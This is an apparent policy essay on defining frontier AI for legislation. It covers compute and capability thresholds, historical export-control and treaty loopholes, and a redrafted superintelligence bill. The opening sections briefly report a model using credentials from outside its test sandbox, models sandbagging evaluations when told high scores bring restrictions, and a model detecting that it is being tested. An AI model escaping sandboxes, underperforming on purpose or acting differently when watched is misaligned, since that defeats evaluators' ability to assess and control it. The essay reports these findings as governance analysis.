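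A newer model can be more capable than its predecessor and misbehave less often. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2, released in November, its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the older Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 would therefore be the greater concern under a capability threshold, but a much smaller one under a threshold based on this behaviour.

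### Why companies test capabilities

The companies use capability thresholds mainly because they can test a capability before anyone suffers harm. OpenAI writes that it published its framework well before models had such advanced abilities, so that it could spot progress and plan its response. Estimating risk also requires assumptions about attackers, their access to the model and society's defences. Aviation engineers can draw on records of past failures, but AI companies have no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics. A company required to keep its estimated risk below a fixed number would also be tempted to produce a low estimate.

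Capability tests leave room for judgement too. Zvi complains that Anthropic doesn't specify what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the company's higher biological threshold, although he agrees that the model fell short. The tests may also become less reliable as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

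The Safety Report also warns that capabilities may combine in ways that nobody yet understands well. A model might be moderately good at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning but remain below a company's threshold for each. The company could then accurately report that the model had crossed no threshold, even if the three abilities together were enough for the model to get past the company's safeguards.

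## Writing a definition that keeps to one referent

Officials can enforce a law exactly as written and still fail to achieve its purpose if its definitions cover the wrong thing. In the Institute for Law & AI review, Matthijs Maas illustrates this problem, known as governance misspecification, with the US limit on computer exports and a treaty on weapons in space. The export limit is a clear example, but it is open to dispute whether the treaty is one.

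### The export limit on computers

The export limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) soon went out of date. Maas links it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 export-control agreement, but officials were already using it to define a supercomputer in 1993, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*.

The sixth revision, in January 2001, set the limit for countries such as China and Russia at 85,000 MTOPS (Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, 2001). A year later the limit rose to 190,000 (GAO, Congress's audit office, *Export Controls*, 2002), nearly a thousand times the original figure.

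Officials could correct an outdated number, but controlling individual machines was a more serious mistake because buyers could connect many slower computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, at a time when exporting a single computer to China or Russia required a licence only above 28,000 MTOPS. No limit on single machines could have solved this. A technical committee looked at three other ways to measure a computer's performance, and GAO concluded that none of them would deal with clusters either. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that there was still no consensus on what should replace MTOPS.

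The link between a computer's speed and its military use was also weak. In July 1999 the White House acknowledged that its security agencies had found no definite line between computers that were useful to an army and those that were not. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had reported that officials couldn't explain why the limit for military buyers in some countries was 2,000 MTOPS. The study they had relied on concluded that computers below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control.

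A limit on AI training compute can fail in the same ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel is less dangerous than one large model merely because each small model took less compute to train. If the system is no less dangerous, a limit on single models won't cover it, just as the limit on single computers didn't cover clusters.

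### The words "in orbit"

In Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments promised not to "place in orbit around the earth" any objects carrying nuclear weapons. That November the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a "fractional orbital bombardment system". A rocket would put a warhead into a low orbit, where it could avoid some American early-warning radars. An engine would then slow the warhead so that it fell on its target, generally before completing one orbit. When a reporter asked about American agreements with the Soviets, McNamara replied that they had agreed only to keep warheads out of "full orbit", so a fractional orbit was no violation (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967).

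The word "full" does not appear in Article IV. Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the government's space council, pointed this out the next day in a memo quoted in The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*. Welsh argued that an object is in orbit once it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if someone brings it down before it does. Launching the Soviet system with a nuclear warhead would therefore have broken the treaty on Welsh's reading but not on McNamara's.

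Whether the drafters made a mistake depends on what they were trying to prevent. Maas considers the wording a loophole, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* similarly describes Moscow as treating the problem as one of semantics. The Space Review argues that the ban was narrow on purpose. Governments wanted to stop each other from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime, not to outlaw missiles that would stay on the ground until a war began. The Soviets also started developing the weapon in 1962, before the treaty existed, so they cannot have invented it to get round the ban. This argument would be much easier to settle if Article IV had included a sentence describing the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

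### Requirements that conflict

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett drew up six requirements for legal definitions in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, based on European and American law:

| A definition should be | Meaning | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive | It leaves out cases that don't need regulation | Proportionality |
| Not underinclusive | It covers the cases that do | Effectiveness |
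| Precise | People can determine clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty, and the American rule against vague laws |
| Understandable | It follows ordinary language, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | The same |
| Practicable | People can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | It can accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice |

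Maas also says a developer should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether a law will cover it. American developers may lack this certainty now. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, alleges that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

Schuett found that existing definitions of "AI" clearly met only the requirement of flexibility. He judged definitions of particular capabilities precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, but thought that a capability alone would cover both too much and too little. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, for example, but they are not equally dangerous. He therefore recommended combining several elements, as in a law on facial recognition systems built with a particular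 technique and used by police. His favourable view of capabilities rests on simple examples such as moving objects. A capability such as "could materially help someone cause an epidemic" is much harder to define precisely, and Schuett doubted that anyone could define general intelligence well enough for a statute.

No single definition can meet all of these requirements. A threshold of 10^26 operations is precise and lets developers know early whether they are covered, but it leaves out case A. "Able to endanger the public" might cover every dangerous model, but nobody could apply it before training. "Among the most advanced models" adapts as technology improves, so a developer can't know what it will cover next year.

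Legislators chose between these aims when drafting SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the May 2024 version covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations, or enough compute that the model should perform as well as one trained with that many in 2024. This protected the public against missing a capable model, and would probably have included case A. The final version covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. This protected developers against a class that kept growing, and would exclude case C once cheaper computing brought its training cost down to $100 million or less.

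The conflict is less severe if a law uses different definitions for different purposes. Before training starts, a regulator only needs to know which developers to contact. When it later decides whether to restrict a model, it needs to know what that model can do.

### Four definitions and the links between them

A drafter can therefore define four things separately:

1. The regulated object is whatever the duties apply to, such as a model, a system or a company.
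2. The trigger is the fact that brings the object under the law. It can be a crude proxy, provided that people can establish it early.
3. The capability of concern is what officials test for. Its definition should include the test conditions, such as whether the safeguards are on and which tools the testers may add.
4. The harm is the event that the law exists to prevent.

A drafter can check that each definition has one referent by trying to rewrite it without the law's main term, as in Chalmers's test. If the drafter has to replace "frontier model" with "large model" in one clause and "dangerous model" in the next, the law needs two terms.

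The law also needs to state how the four are connected. Legislators would be making two factual claims, that the trigger tends to indicate the capability and that the capability could lead to the harm. Either could be wrong or become wrong, so legislators should write both down as findings, cite their evidence and require somebody to re-examine them. If many models below the threshold turn out to be dangerous, the trigger has to change, but the definition of the harm can stay the same. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that definitions built on a proxy for a proxy are especially likely to stop serving their purpose, and written findings give people something to check the proxy against.

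The choice between "and" and "or" should depend on the consequences. "Or" usually suits a trigger for testing, since testing a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one. "And" is usually better for a criminal ban, because meeting one loosely worded condition should not be enough to send someone to prison.

Finally, the law has to name who decides whether a system has the capability, who hears appeals and who can change each definition. As in Aguilera Briones's audit, it matters whether any of them would profit from the answer. American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so Congress should explicitly grant the power to update a definition. That power should cover more than adjusting a compute threshold, because an agency limited to that might be unable to adopt a better measure if compute stopped being informative.

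### A superintelligence definition, redrafted

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, is a good candidate for redrafting because its definition of superintelligence combines several capabilities with a risk to humanity. The version below keeps the bill's federal testing programme and uses illustrative numbers.

1. **Object.** A "system" is an AI model together with the tools that its developer uses or supplies with it.
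2. **Trigger.** A developer must submit a system for testing if the model is general-purpose and took more than 10^25 operations to train, if it learned mainly from biological data and took more than 10^23, or if the agency has published evidence that the system may have a capability described in clause 3 or 4.
3. **Superintelligence.** A system is superintelligent if, with its safeguards off and any tools that a skilled team could add within a month, it outperforms nine in ten qualified professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks on the agency's published list, and can complete month-long projects from that list without human help.
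4. **Other capabilities of concern.** The agency tests separately, under the same conditions, whether a system could materially help someone cause an epidemic, and whether it can improve its own test scores by a stated amount without human help. Neither ability makes a system superintelligent.
5. **Harm.** The purpose of this Act is to prevent AI systems from contributing materially to an incident that kills more than 1,000 people, and to prevent people from permanently losing the ability to stop or correct AI systems.
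6. **Findings.** Congress finds that systems meeting clause 2 are more likely than others to have the capabilities in clauses 3 and 4, and that those capabilities could lead to the harms in clause 5. Each year the agency must publish the evidence for and against both findings.
7. **Decisions.** The agency decides whether a system has a capability, and the developer can appeal to an independent panel. The agency can change the thresholds in clause 2 or replace compute with another measure. Only Congress can change clauses 3 to 5.

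Clause 3 replaces the bill's phrase "easily be modified" with a test of whether a skilled team could make the modification within a month. Clause 4 separates self-improvement from superintelligence. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* suggests defining recursive self-improvement as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", but a spam filter that learns from its users' corrections might meet that definition. The redraft therefore requires a measured improvement made without human help.

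The two versions treat the invented systems differently:

| System | Triggers testing under S. 2938? | Superintelligent under S. 2938? | Triggers testing under the redraft? | Superintelligent under the redraft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: matches professionals at most computer-based work | No | Only if it can also work alone for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control | Yes | No |
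| Case B: biology model that could help cause an epidemic | No | No | Yes, if it learned mainly from biological data | No, but it has another capability of concern |
| Case C: large model, ordinary for its year | Yes | Only if ordinary models meet all three conditions by then | Yes | No |

Under the original bill, only the least worrying of the three systems would trigger testing. Under the redraft, all three would, and the test results would then distinguish them. Case C's developer would have to pay for tests that find nothing alarming. Case A matches professionals but does not outperform nine in ten of them, so it is not superintelligent. A legislator who thought human-level AI deserved the same treatment could lower the numbers in clause 3 without changing the other clauses.

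Some of these improvements come from different policy choices rather than better drafting. Lowering the compute threshold brings in case A, and a separate threshold for biological models, borrowed from President Biden's 2023 order, brings in case B. A senator could reasonably object that a bill about superintelligence should not cover biology tools. The redraft also leaves the agency's task list somewhat vague. A list made up mostly of legal drafting tasks and one made up mostly of laboratory planning tasks might give opposite results for the same system. But the list would be public, so critics could challenge particular tasks.

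### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws on frontier AI apply instead to large developers, and their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on certain AI research and development. They compare AI companies with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because financial products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug rules, by contrast, apply to each product because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

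Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report on every "new model" has to define when a model is new. A law that applies to the company can avoid this question by requiring regular reports on any important new capability in its systems. It can also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety checks.

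The main weakness is that a small company may own a dangerous model. The law would cover Case B if a billion-dollar laboratory had built it, but not if a university spin-off had. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and write that they have no very good answer to this.

Their sample wording also depends on a definition of advanced AI. Only spending on models intended for a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", counts toward the $1 billion. A company's accountants would therefore have to decide which projects were meant to produce something very like AGI. With a threshold this high, the answer may be obvious for the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, but the accountants' decision would matter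 for a company near the threshold.

Company size works best as an addition to the four definitions. A law could require large developers to protect their secrets and report regularly, and require testing for any model that meets the trigger, whoever built it.

### Agencies, lists and broad standards

Congress could instead leave the whole definition to an agency. Maldonado proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with the private sector, and update it regularly. An agency usually has more technical expertise than a legislature and can act faster. Even so, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review can add several months. Agencies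 can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China.

Courts may also object if Congress delegates too much. Under the major questions doctrine, they require clear permission from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political significance. A definition that determines which AI products can be sold might well be such a matter. It would be safer for Congress itself to define the harm and the capability, and let the agency set the trigger.

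Lawfare describes another option that the executive branch is considering, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. But someone would still have to define "frontier AI developer" to determine who had to join.

A list of dangerous capabilities is more specific and would cover case B without referring to compute or generality. But if the list also served as the trigger, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities in their own models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. A separate trigger reduces that problem because the developer has to submit the model for testing before anyone knows the result.

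Lists also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. Under American chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency instead lists the substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any other substance counts as new and needs a licence. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar models until regulators understood them. Chemists can determine whether two samples are the same substance, but it is harder to tell whether two AI models are the same, because they can give nearly identical answers in ordinary use and behave very differently under attack.

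The definitions so far have been rules, which fix in advance what counts. A standard sets a general aim and leaves a court or regulator to apply it to each case. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. SB 1047 included a similar standard, requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. Standards remain useful as technology changes, and they are hard to game because they set no fixed threshold for a company to stay just below. But a company may not learn what "reasonable" means until a court decides, after people have been hurt.

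Schuett quotes the legal scholars Casey and Lemley, who argue that the law needs rules against unsafe driving and doesn't have to decide whether a partly autonomous car is a robot. Their argument is persuasive for cars because courts have judged car accidents for a century, but judges have hardly any comparable experience with frontier AI. A standard is also a poor basis for criminal punishment, given the American rule against vague laws. A sensible division uses rules to determine who has duties and standards to determine how carefully they must act.

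Better definitions would not settle how demanding those duties should be. AEI regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments.

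### Gaming, ageing and litigation

A more exact definition is easier for a company to plan around. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some methods of counting compute would let developers leave out large parts of their work, including discarded branches of a training run. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4×10^24 operations, makes ten versions of it with 2×10^24 operations each, and keeps only the best. The whole project takes 2.4×10^25 operations. If discarded versions don't count, the developer reports 6×10^24 and stays below a threshold of 10^25.

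Counting the discarded versions would close this gap, but companies will find others. A law can limit the benefit of exploiting them if it uses more than one trigger and lets the agency bring a system under the law based on published evidence, as clause 2 of the redraft does. A developer that stayed just under the compute threshold would then avoid automatic testing but could still be tested. The drawback is that honest developers would have less certainty in advance, since they might also be asked for tests unexpectedly.

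The objection that definitions become outdated is harder to answer, because Congress has already tried a similar remedy. A 1998 law required the President to justify each change to the computer export limits in a report on the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security. In 2000 GAO found the two latest reports inadequate because they left out clusters, covered only some of the military uses and did not explain how those uses would affect national security. Officials had changed the limits without properly re-examining the reasons for them. A law that relies on revisable findings therefore also needs somebody independent who can reject a poor review. Every review should examine whether people can now get the same capability by a route the definition doesn't cover.

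Four definitions also make a law longer, and each gives a company's lawyers another term to dispute. Short definitions don't prevent lawsuits either, as the case about the "small electric motor" shows. Separate definitions at least make it clearer what a lawsuit is about. For example, if a developer disputes its compute count, the court can look at training records without deciding whether AI threatens humanity.

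The findings create a bigger risk of litigation. A developer might argue that it owes no duty because Congress was wrong about models like its own. The law should therefore provide that the trigger applies even to a developer who disputes the findings, and that challenges to them belong in the annual review. Even with that protection, a simple reporting duty probably doesn't justify seven clauses, and one clear trigger may be enough. The extra length is easier to justify in a law like the Sanders–Casar ban, where a mistake about the definition could send an engineer to prison or leave a dangerous system on the market.
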